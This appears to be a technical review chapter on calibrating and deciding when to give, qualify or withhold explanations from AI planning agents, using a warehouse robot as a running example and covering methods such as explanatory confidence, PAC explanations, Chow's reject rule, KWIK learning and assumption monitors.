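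The paper doesn't state its prior. If it was one half, the samples hardly changed the confidence for the three foils on the first screen, even though they eliminated every rival candidate. The book points out that if the vocabulary is complete, the only remaining candidate must be right, because something must have been missing when the action failed. The formula leaves this out because it uses only the successes to calculate the confidence in each candidate.

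A developer can add the missing step by updating the confidence on the foil's failure. If the last candidate is a precondition, the foil was certain to fail. If it isn't, the foil failed for some reason outside the vocabulary. Let u be the chance that such a reason was present. The failure then multiplies the odds that the candidate is a precondition by 1/u. If u is 10%, a confidence of 50.4% rises to 91%.

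These experiments are too small to show whether the confidences are calibrated, that is, whether claims with 50% confidence are true about half the time. Even with perfect calibration, three claims in a row at 50% would all be correct one time in eight. A developer could test calibration by generating hundreds of foils in a domain with known rules, then sorting the explanations into bins by confidence, as Park and colleagues do for predictions.

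Sreedharan and colleagues also asked students to choose between two explanations of the same foil, one that named the missing precondition and one that only identified which action failed and where. Of 20 participants, 19 preferred the one with the precondition. They rated its completeness at about 3.5 out of 5, and the few who commented generally wanted to know more about the model, such as which actions would have been possible.

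In the study on costs, participants compared the concept-based explanation with a list of what each action in the foil cost. According to the main table, 16 of 20 participants preferred the concept-based explanation, but according to the appendix, 14 did. A one-sided binomial test gives a p-value of 0.006 for 16 and 0.058 for 14, so only the first is below the usual 0.05 threshold. The published p-value of 0.03 matches neither count. The evidence that people prefer concept-based explanations is therefore strong for preconditions but uncertain for costs. Neither study tested whether people can make good use of a stated confidence.

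### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that irrelevant concepts are equally common at successful pushes and elsewhere. Sreedharan and colleagues checked this in the game with a switch by comparing, for each action, how often each irrelevant concept appeared when the action was possible with how often it appeared overall. The largest difference was 0.018, and the average was below 0.005.

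A difference of 0.018 can make the confidence far too high for a very common fact, though it is harmless for a fact that holds half the time. Suppose a fact holds in 98% of all states and in 99.8% of the states where a push works. After 292 successful pushes with the fact present, the formula gives a confidence of 95%. With the correct frequency of 99.8%, it would give less than 9%. The corresponding assumption for costs was less accurate, with differences of up to 0.11 and an average just under 0.05.

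The experiments also assumed the concepts were independent. Sreedharan and colleagues didn't test this assumption because they could see that many of the students' concepts were correlated or even described the same thing. In the earlier example, the switch and the green light beside it agree in 99.9% of states. If each is on half the time, nine successes raise the confidence in both claims to 96%, although the data don't favour either one.

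The general version of their formula replaces p with the frequency of a fact given all the others. The light is almost always green when the switch is on, and vice versa, so neither fact counts as evidence that it matters once the other is given. Confidence in each claim therefore stays near 5%. This correctly reflects that the samples can't separate the two facts, but it hides how strongly the samples suggest that one of them matters.

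Sreedharan and colleagues assume the classifier's error rates are correct because they have no other measure. Those rates may be wrong in the part of the warehouse the supervisor asks about. If the classifier errs 5% of the time in a dark aisle, each "off" reading should divide the odds by about 10. Using 0.54% in the formula instead divides them by 93 and may lead to discarding a true precondition.

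An incomplete vocabulary can go unnoticed, because a fact that happens to stand in for the missing concept may survive the search and receive a high confidence. Adding compound facts, such as "switch on or override held", partly fixes this, and the software can build them without asking anyone. Pairing the 20 facts gives 190 new candidates. If the prior for each candidate falls to 1/210, a compound that holds in 75% of states needs 29 successes to reach 95% confidence, which still takes little computation in a simulator.

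Finally, the confidence applies to a claim about the simulator's rules, not to the agent's reasons for acting. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the agent reasons correctly from its internal model, and they warn that an agent that doesn't could gain undeserved trust. For example, "pushing needs the switch on" may have a 99% probability of being true without being the reason the robot carried the crate.

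### Later work on the vocabulary

The book proposes a way to find a missing concept. The software shows the user the state in which the foil failed beside one in which the same action worked, and asks the user what the second state has that the first lacks. It then shows more successful states to check the answer. Choosing states that closely resemble the failure keeps the number of differences small. The method works only if the user already has the concept. According to the book, there was no known general method for teaching a user a new concept.

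*Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (2022) describes PRESCA, a system that learns a new concept from the user and tries to ask as few questions as possible. It is meant to let people state preferences about an agent's behaviour, but the learned concept could equally be used in an explanation. *State2Explanation* (2023) extends concepts from facts about one state to patterns over several states and actions. For example, "rotate wrist" describes a movement that no single state contains.

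Newer systems often use a pretrained language or vision model to diagnose failures. *RAIDER* (2025) is a language-model agent that detects and explains problems with a robot's actions. Errors in grounding, the step that links words to objects in the scene, caused 21.1% of its wrong explanations, compared with 60% and 50% for two simpler prompts that left out this step. A pretrained model could replace the trained classifiers, but the developer would still have to measure how often it gets each fact wrong.

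A wrong diagnosis can also leave the robot stuck. In *ViPlan* (2025), a benchmark for planning from images, some models misidentified why an action was impossible, then repeated it or alternated between two impossible actions until the episode ended.

### Formulas with a PAC guarantee

A second approach gives the user a short formula for how a model behaves in some region and bounds how often the formula is wrong. An early example is Anchors (2018), which looks for a simple rule under which a model almost always makes the same prediction, and uses sampling to estimate how often it does. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha object in *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) that, with such methods, other cases that fit the explanation may still receive different predictions.

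*Probably Approximately Correct Explanations of Machine Learning Models via Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Neider and Ghosh, 2020) offers a full (ε, δ) guarantee. Its system, pacX, treats the model as a black box. Suppose the robot uses a neural network to predict whether a push will work, and the supervisor asks about states near door B.

1. One program proposes a formula that fits all the examples so far, such as "a push works if the switch is on and the gripper is empty".
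2. A second program draws random states and compares the formula with the network.
3. If they disagree on any state near door B, the second program returns those states as counterexamples and the first proposes a new formula.
4. If they never disagree, pacX stops and outputs the formula.

The number of states drawn in each round comes from the same formula used for the random tests for hidden automata, which keeps the total chance of failure below δ however many rounds the search takes. With ε = δ = 0.05, the search draws 74 states in the first round and 88 in the second.

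The search may never end, but Neider and Ghosh prove that it ends if the user allows only finitely many formulas, though pacX may then report that none of them fits. It also ends if a perfect formula exists and the first program always proposes the simplest formula that fits.

In a toy test on a decision tree that recognises fish, pacX found the right formula, "has fins and does not breathe", in 0.42 seconds after about 130 random checks. For neural networks on three standard datasets, every search reached the 300-second limit without a guarantee, and the unfinished formulas agreed with the networks 69%, 85% and 89% of the time. Removing the restrictions on the formula's form made the first program faster, but the formulas became much longer.

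The guarantee is also weak when the region is rare, because it counts disagreements only inside the region but measures their share of all states. If only 1% of the drawn states are near door B, any formula is wrong in at most 1% of draws and so meets a tolerance of 5%. To avoid this, the developer has to draw the test states from the region itself. Even then, a formula that wrongly includes "lights on" would pass if the lights are nearly always on there.

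### Facts that nearly settle the prediction

An abductive explanation is a set of facts about a case that is enough to fix the model's prediction, whatever the other facts may be. For example, if "switch off" is enough for the model to predict that pushing fails, then in that model pushing works only when the switch is on. Logical solvers can prove such statements exactly for some types of model, but the set of facts is often too large to be useful.

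*Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva, 2023) shortens the list of facts by allowing exceptions. At least a chosen fraction T of all possible inputs that match the listed facts must receive the same prediction. In the paper's example of a small decision tree with three features, the prediction is certain only when all three are listed. With T = 0.7, the third feature alone is enough, because 14 of the 20 inputs with the same value for that feature get the same prediction.

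Finding the shortest list is difficult because adding a true fact can lower the share. Suppose a model predicts that pushes of heavy crates always fail and that pushes of light crates fail half the time, with equal numbers of each. The share of predicted failures is 75% if the list leaves out the weight and 50% if it includes "the crate is light". Izza and colleagues therefore settle for a list from which no single fact can be removed. The length of that list can depend on the order of removal. In their example, a program that tries to drop the third feature first ends up with the other two, a longer explanation than another order would give. In earlier tests on decision trees, though, 99.8% of such lists had no smaller subset that would also work.

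T is a share of possible inputs, not a probability that the explanation is true. The definition also weights all inputs equally, including ones that never occur in the warehouse.

Chagas and colleagues keep the exact version but add a minimum for the model's own confidence. Suppose a model gives a push a 93% chance of failing and the explanation is "switch off". The same explanation might cover states in which the model puts the chance at only 51%. Their method keeps enough facts in the explanation that the model's confidence reaches a chosen level in every state the explanation covers. In tests on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, ordinary explanations often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in the original case. Raising the guarantee made the explanations only modestly longer. Because the confidence comes from the model, an overconfident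 model still produces an overconfident explanation.

### Explanations that share one set of data

Some methods fit a separate simple model around each case but reuse one fixed dataset for all of them, giving more weight to points near the case. A simple model may then fit the few points near its case and fail on new ones. *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability* (Nagarajan and Li, 2021) bounds the error on new points.

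Mirrored neighbourhood fidelity measures how well an explanation made for one case predicts the original model's output on a new, neighbouring case. It is the average squared error of these predictions. The more common measure tests each explanation on artificial points around its own case, and these points may be unrealistic.

The average error on new cases is at most the average error on the dataset plus a term that grows with ρ/√m, where m is the number of data points. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if they all coincide and √m if they are entirely separate. If they are separate, more data don't tighten the bound. In several regression tasks, reasonably wide neighbourhoods gave a ρ of about m^0.2. With 10,000 points, ρ/√m is then about 0.06, compared with 0.01 for identical neighbourhoods and 1 for separate ones.

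Nagarajan and Li say that their bounds become prohibitively large for data with many dimensions. The bound also covers only the average over all explanations, so the explanation the supervisor receives may be much worse.

### Checking a claim in every model that the data allow

A developer can also keep a confidence set, which contains the true model with probability at least 1 − δ, and test the claim in each model in the set. If the claim holds in all of them, it holds in the true model whenever the set contains that model.

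Suppose the robot estimates that carrying the crate succeeds with probability 0.82 and pushing it with probability 0.74. If both estimates are accurate to ±0.03, the intervals don't overlap, so "carrying was better" is true in every model consistent with them. At ±0.05 the intervals overlap and don't support the claim on their own.

Carrying can be better than pushing in every allowed model even when the two plans' intervals overlap. For example, both plans may cross the same slippery aisle, and all the uncertainty may be about that aisle. Any model that makes carrying less likely to succeed then makes pushing less likely to succeed too. The developer should therefore compare the two plans within each model. For a large MDP, this means searching for the allowed model least favourable to the claim, which can take much more computation than comparing two intervals.

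One confidence set can support any number of claims, including answers to foils that the supervisor thinks of after seeing the data. Suppose the robot gives 100 explanations, each with an explanatory confidence of 95%. Even if these confidences are well calibrated, about five explanations will be false on average. If the robot instead gives 100 explanations that all hold throughout one 95% confidence set, there is at least a 95% chance that all 100 are true.

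The check can also be too strict. After 100 successful pushes with the switch on, the rule that ignores the switch still fits every trial. If the confidence set contains all the rules that fit, "pushing needs the switch on" fails the check, although its explanatory confidence is almost 1. The Bayesian calculation is therefore more useful for preconditions learned from successes, provided its prior and frequencies are sound. The confidence set is better suited to comparing plans, because the data can narrow the values until only one ranking of the plans remains possible.

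| Method | What it promises | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory confidence | The probability that one claim is true | Prior, frequency of each fact, classifier error rates, vocabulary |
| pacX | With probability 1 − δ, the formula disagrees with the model on less than a share ε of inputs | Independent draws from the cases of interest |
| Probabilistic abductive explanation | At least a share T of inputs with the listed facts get the same prediction | A way to count or sample the model's inputs |
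| Claim checked across a confidence set | With probability 1 − δ, every claim that passes is true | A set that contains the true model with that probability |

Only the first and last methods give a probability that a claim about the target system is true. pacX and the abductive methods describe a given model, so if the robot's neural network has learned a false rule about the switch, they can reproduce that rule accurately and with a valid guarantee.

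## Deciding whether to give, qualify or withhold an explanation

Whether the robot should give the explanation depends on the 86% confidence and also on how much a wrong explanation would harm the supervisor and how much a right one would help her.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose a right explanation gains b, a wrong one costs w, and giving none counts as zero. If the explanation is right with probability p, giving it is worth pb − (1 − p)w on average. This is positive when

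p > w / (w + b).

If a wrong explanation does nine times as much harm as a right one does good (w = 9b), the threshold is 0.9. Withholding an explanation may also do harm, for instance if the supervisor then has to call an engineer. If that harm is s, the threshold falls to (w − s) / (w + b), which is 0.7 for w = 9b and s = 2b.

At a threshold of 0.9, the software would have withheld all four explanations for Montezuma's Revenge, whose confidences were about 0.504 and 0.860. All four were correct, so the user would have had to work out from failed attempts which feature of the screen mattered. The problem may be how the confidences were computed rather than the threshold. If explanations with a confidence of 0.504 really are wrong half the time, showing one leaves the user worse off by about 4b on average, so withholding them is right. But the earlier correction for the foil's failure, with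 a 10% chance of an unlisted reason, raises the two confidences to 0.91 and 0.98, and all four explanations pass. A developer whose system withholds too many explanations should therefore check how it computes confidence before lowering the threshold.

### Adding a qualified explanation

The robot can also give the explanation with a warning and a quick way to check it. Suppose a right explanation saves the supervisor 10 minutes and a wrong one costs her 90, which gives a threshold of 0.9. The qualified version asks her to turn on the switch and try one push before doing anything else, which takes 3 minutes and shows whether the explanation is right. The average values in minutes are

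- plain explanation: 10p − 90(1 − p)
- qualified explanation: 10p − 3
- no explanation: 0.

The qualified explanation is better than silence when p is above 0.3. The plain explanation is better than the qualified one only when 90(1 − p) is below 3, so p must exceed 0.967. With the qualified option available, the robot can give many explanations that it would otherwise have withheld, but it also needs a higher p to give one without a warning.

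| Claim and evidence | Confidence | Two options | Three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, 5 successful pushes | 63% | Withhold | Qualify |
| Switch, 9 successful pushes | 96% | Give | Qualify |
| Switch, 100 successful pushes | Almost 100% | Give | Give |
| Aisle lights, 100 successful pushes | 5.5% | Withhold | Withhold |

These figures assume that the supervisor always makes the check. If she skips it half the time and acts on the explanation anyway, qualifying the explanation is better than withholding it only above 0.85.

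### Chow's rule and the price of coverage

Engineers faced the same problem when they built machines to read printed characters. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, considered how a machine that may reject a smudged character could achieve either the lowest expected loss or the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the modern form of Chow's rule. If the loss is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and c for a rejection, the best policy is to reject whenever the most probable answer has a probability of at most 1 − c.

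This is the threshold derived above. Compared with giving a right explanation, withholding one loses b and giving a wrong one loses w + b, so c = b / (w + b) and 1 − c = w / (w + b). The value of c may also differ from case to case, so a robot can require more certainty before it gives an explanation that might send someone under a raised load.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold a probability lies. After 100 successful pushes with the switch on, even a badly chosen prior wouldn't change the decision. Errors matter when the probability is near the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*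 (2000) shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A robot could likewise set a higher threshold for claims about facts that nearly always hold, because a small error in their frequency can greatly inflate its confidence in those claims.

A system that answers only some questions is doing selective prediction. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, describe the trade-off between coverage and accuracy as the central difficulty in training such a system. The usual way to display it is a curve of accuracy against rejection rate. Suppose a developer has established the true reasons for 1,000 past questions:

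| Give explanations with confidence above | Coverage | Wrong among all those given | Wrong among those just added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.80 | 70% | 6.3% | 12% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 12.7% | 35% |
| 0 | 100% | 18.9% | 75% |

With w = 9b, an explanation is worth giving only if its probability of being wrong is no more than 10%. This limit applies to each explanation, and a set with an average error rate below 10% can still include many that exceed it. A cutoff of 0.80, for example, adds 300 explanations to the first 400, and 6.3% of all 700 are wrong. But 12% of the added 300 are wrong, so they gain 264b and lose 324b, and as a group they leave the user worse off.

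Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that the error rate of an optimal system can be computed from its rejection rates alone. This works because raising the threshold slightly rejects exactly the cases at the threshold, whose chance of error is already known. The true answers are therefore not needed, provided the probabilities are right. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) instead uses conformal prediction to get error guarantees that do not depend on the form of the distribution.

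### Learners that know what they know

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) presents KWIK, a framework for learners that must answer accurately or decline to answer. At each step, the learner receives an input, which an adversary may have chosen. It either gives an answer or replies "don't know", in which case it observes the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer in the run must be within ε of the truth, and the number of "don't know" replies must stay within a fixed limit.

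In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses among three routes whose costs depend on three unknown weights. It tries the middle route first, which costs 13. An ordinary fit to the observed costs predicts 14 for each of the other two, so the agent would take the middle route forever and could explain its choice by saying that the top route costs more, although the top route actually costs 12. A KWIK learner detects that the observed costs determine the bottom route's cost but not the cost of one stretch of the top route, so it tries the top route next.

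| What the robot learns | Largest number of "don't know" replies |
|---|---|
| One probability, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 | 185 |
| Any rule from a finite class H, without noise | \|H\| − 1 |
| Preconditions of a push, at most 3 of the 20 facts | 1,350 |
| Preconditions of a push, any of the 20 facts | 1,048,575 |
| All transitions of an MDP with n states and m actions | On the order of (n²m/ε²) · ln(nm/δ) |

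The method for finite classes answers only when every rule that still fits the data gives the same answer, as in the version-space test for a push. Each "don't know" then eliminates at least one rule.

The PAC bound needed only 338 samples for the same precondition lists because its states came from a fixed distribution. Suppose a push needs all 20 facts, and a hostile questioner asks first about the state with no true facts, then about the states with one true fact, and so on. After each failure, the push might still require exactly the facts that are true in the next state, so the learner has to say "don't know" for every state except the last. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) calls this demand for certainty excessively strong. *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression* (2012) notes that KWIK methods can learn preconditions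 if the number of preconditions has a known limit. This limit is why the figure in the third row is much smaller.

KWIK is the extreme case in which w is infinite and the threshold is 1, as *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) observes. Later work relaxed KWIK by allowing the learner a fixed number of mistakes, according to *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016).

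KWIK covers predictions but not the reasons for them. If the switch and the lights are both off, the rules "pushing needs the switch" and "pushing needs the lights" both predict that a push will fail. A KWIK learner may therefore predict the failure with certainty while the reason is still undetermined. The developer has to check whether the remaining rules also give the same reason. Li and colleagues also left open what to do when the true rule lies outside the learner's hypothesis class.

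### Withholding explanations, decisions or both

A robot can withhold an explanation and still act. In *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy*, Frost, Lipton and colleagues (2024) built models in which a short decision list handles the cases it covers, and an opaque model such as a neural network decides the rest without an explanation. The robot's list might read "if the switch is off, carry; otherwise, if the crate weighs over 50 kg, carry; otherwise, ask the network". The rule that fires decides the case, so a reason read from the list always correctly explains what the robot did, though the rule may be wrong about the warehouse.

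Frost and colleagues' algorithm builds a list of rules one at a time. Among the rules that cover enough of the remaining training cases, it picks the one with the lowest mistake rate, and it stops when the list reaches the target coverage. Suppose the best possible list has k rules, coverage c and a mistake rate of b among the cases it covers. They prove that the algorithm finds a list with at most 4k rules, coverage of at least c/2 and a mistake rate of at most 4b on the training data.

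On 13 datasets, the lists covered 68.6% of test cases on average, ranging from 12.4% for a heart disease dataset to 99.9% for one on reoffending. Accuracy was on average only 0.2 percentage points lower than with the opaque model alone. These are measured results, and the paper's guarantee for new cases would have required far more data. For five rules chosen from 1,000, with at least half the cases covered and ε = δ = 0.05, the guarantee requires about 1.4 million examples, while the largest dataset had 41,188.

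Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, argue that when the explanation for a decision is poor, a system should withhold both the explanation and the decision. Their system, REX, learns to recognise poor explanations from labelled examples and from automatic measures of whether an explanation reflects the model's reasoning and whether it stays the same when recomputed.

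Their results show that confidence in a decision is a bad guide to the quality of its explanation. They score each method by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one, so guessing scores 0.5. On sleep-stage data, the model's confidence scored 0.24, so its more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. REX scored 0.77 on the same data and between 0.67 and 0.99 across five datasets. The comparison favours REX because the two automatic measures it takes as inputs also helped determine which explanations counted as good.

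In a harder test, real users judged 1,050 explanations of a model that predicts whether a football shot will score, with five ratings per explanation. REX scored 0.64, the model's confidence 0.46 and a test for unusual inputs 0.39. REX did best, but it would still accept many poor explanations. The ratings reflect whether people found an explanation convincing, so an accurate report of a model's bad reason would probably get a low rating, even though an engineer would want to see it.

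A system can also withhold an explanation temporarily while it works on a better one. *Selective Explanations* (2024) describes a system that produces explanations with a fast learned model, detects those likely to be poor, and improves them with a slower sampling method. The warehouse robot could similarly run more trial pushes whenever its confidence is too low.

### When a high confidence isn't enough

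The confidence formula can give a figure near 100% in situations it was not designed for, so an explanation system needs other criteria for withholding an explanation.

If no candidate reasons remain, either the vocabulary is incomplete or the software misread something and discarded the true reason. Either way, the robot can report that the push fails in the simulator, but it should not present the least bad candidate as the reason.

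Another reason to qualify or withhold an explanation is that the question falls outside the sampled region. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, for cases where the model can't distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones, from novelty rejection, for cases unlike the training data. A confidence threshold handles only ambiguity, because a model can assign high confidence to a prediction about a state unlike any in its training data. A separate check can compare the state with the sampled ones before the model is used.

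Closeness to the samples is useful only if the system behaves similarly in similar states. *Identifying Regions of Trusted Predictions* (Ananthakrishnan, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes guarantees that hold on average over all cases, over one region, or at a single point. Earlier work had shown that useful guarantees for a single point are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. The paper obtains one by assuming that the probability of an outcome changes gradually. If the chance that a push works changes by at most one percentage point per kilogram, trials with 40 kg crates give the chance for a 45 kg crate to within five points, plus the sampling error. For a 100 kg crate the margin is 60 points, so the robot should withhold the explanation.

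The remaining reason is a failed assumption, which may become apparent only after the robot is in use. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) proposes a monitor for each assumption behind a safety proof. Developers list the assumptions and work out when each one matters. They then build monitors that estimate the probability that each assumption holds at a given moment, and combine these estimates according to a logical formula.

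The paper's example is an underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline. The proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle moves as modelled and that its obstacle detector neither misses obstacles nor raises false alarms. The proof doesn't need the assumption about missed obstacles when the detector reports an obstacle, or the one about false alarms when it reports none. Leaving out the irrelevant assumption in each case stops the combined confidence from being needlessly low. The formula printed in the paper attaches these two assumptions to the wrong cases.

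For the warehouse robot, a monitor could check the switch classifier by occasionally having someone look at the switch. At the assumed error rate of 0.54%, the chance of three or more errors in 50 checks is about 0.3%, so three errors would be good reason to stop trusting the confidence formula. The assumption that the simulator matches the warehouse matters only when the explanation is about the warehouse rather than the robot's planner.

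Ruchkin and colleagues warn against multiplying the probabilities of individual assumptions, because assumptions often fail together. For example, dirt on a camera can spoil several readings at once. If three assumptions each hold with probability 95%, the probability that all three hold is between 85% and 95%. If a claim has 98% confidence when all three hold, its overall probability is at least 83%, which calls for a qualified explanation.

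The 2021 paper only sketched this plan. A follow-up from the same group, *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2022), derived bounds on the calibration of the combined confidence. In its two case studies, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations.

### Checking the stated confidence

All these thresholds assume that explanations given at 90% are right about 90% of the time. Suppose a developer investigates 100 such explanations and finds that 82 were right. If each had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the probability of 82 or fewer would be

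Σ (from i = 0 to 82) C(100, i) · 0.9^i · 0.1^(100 − i) ≈ 0.010.

If the system's stated confidence were accurate, a result this bad would occur by luck in about one check in a hundred, so the system is very probably overconfident. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true rate runs from about 73% to 89%. With w = 9b, the 82 right explanations gained 82b and the 18 wrong ones lost 162b, so giving no explanations would have served users better. The robot should treat these explanations as roughly 80% reliable and qualify them until the developer has corrected the formula and tested it on new cases.

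One bad result is weaker evidence if she looked at many groups of explanations. With ten independent groups, all well calibrated, there is about a 10% chance that at least one gives a result this unlikely.

Passing this check is only weak evidence that the robot's confidences are accurate. With a 5% threshold on the tail probability, the developer raises an alarm only if 84 or fewer of 100 answers are right. A system that is right 85% of the time would pass 57% of the time. She should also check a random sample of the explanations that the robot withheld. If most of those were right, the confidences are too low, and checking only the explanations it gave would never reveal this.

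### Wording a qualified explanation

A qualified explanation should specify which part is in doubt and, where possible, include an easy way to test it. The supervisor can't tell from "possibly" alone what is uncertain or what to do about it.

| Source of doubt | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Few trials | "I think the push failed because the switch was off, but I have tried only a few pushes. Turn it on and try one push before changing anything else." |
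| Two reasons fit equally well | "Either the switch or the lights could explain this. My trials can't tell them apart." |
| No listed fact fits | "The push fails in my simulator, but none of the facts I track explains why." |
| Unfamiliar state | "I have no trials of pushing in the dark, so I can't say whether it would have worked." |
| Doubtful reading | "Pushing needs the switch on. I read it as off, but that reading may be wrong." |

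If an explanation includes a number for confidence, it should be the probability that the claim is true or the record of similar explanations, such as "about eight in ten explanations like this have been right", rather than the model's overall accuracy.

Experiments with language models suggest that the wording of uncertainty affects how much people rely on an answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and got more answers right. The impersonal "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

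Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Readers' estimates were more accurate when the wording of the explanation reflected the model's confidence.

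Both studies concerned answers to questions, which readers cannot simply test. A supervisor who can test a switch in three minutes may react differently. The results still support using a short first-person warning rather than a long list of caveats.

### When silence misleads

A robot that explains only its clear cases can seem better understood than it is. In the earlier table, a supervisor who sees only the explanations above 0.80 finds 6.3% of them wrong, although the system would be wrong on 18.9% if it answered every question. The robot may also withhold explanations most often from the people who most need them. Suppose it answers 90% of 950 questions from the day shift but only 20% of 50 from the night shift. Its overall coverage is 86.5%, which hides the low coverage on the night shift.

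Withholding explanations can also help an operator hide information. A company could raise the threshold for answering questions about accidents, then say that the evidence was too weak.

Publishing coverage separately for each shift and type of question shows where coverage is uneven. To guard against abuse, the operator can set the thresholds before the questions arrive, give a reason for each refusal, and keep the withheld explanations and their confidences for an outside auditor. The auditor can then check whether refusals are based on the evidence or on the operator's interests. None of these measures works if the operator also controls how confidence is calculated and nobody else can repeat the calculation.

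When the robot withholds an explanation, it can still report to the supervisor which action failed, what it tried and whom to ask, since all of these may be certain even when the reason isn't.

These measures aren't enough for someone who has a right to a reason, such as a worker whom an automated system has suspended. Frost and colleagues accept that their partly opaque models may be unsuitable where regulators require an explanation for every decision. There, the operator can use a model simple enough to explain in every case, accepting any loss of accuracy, or refer unexplained cases to a person who can give reasons.
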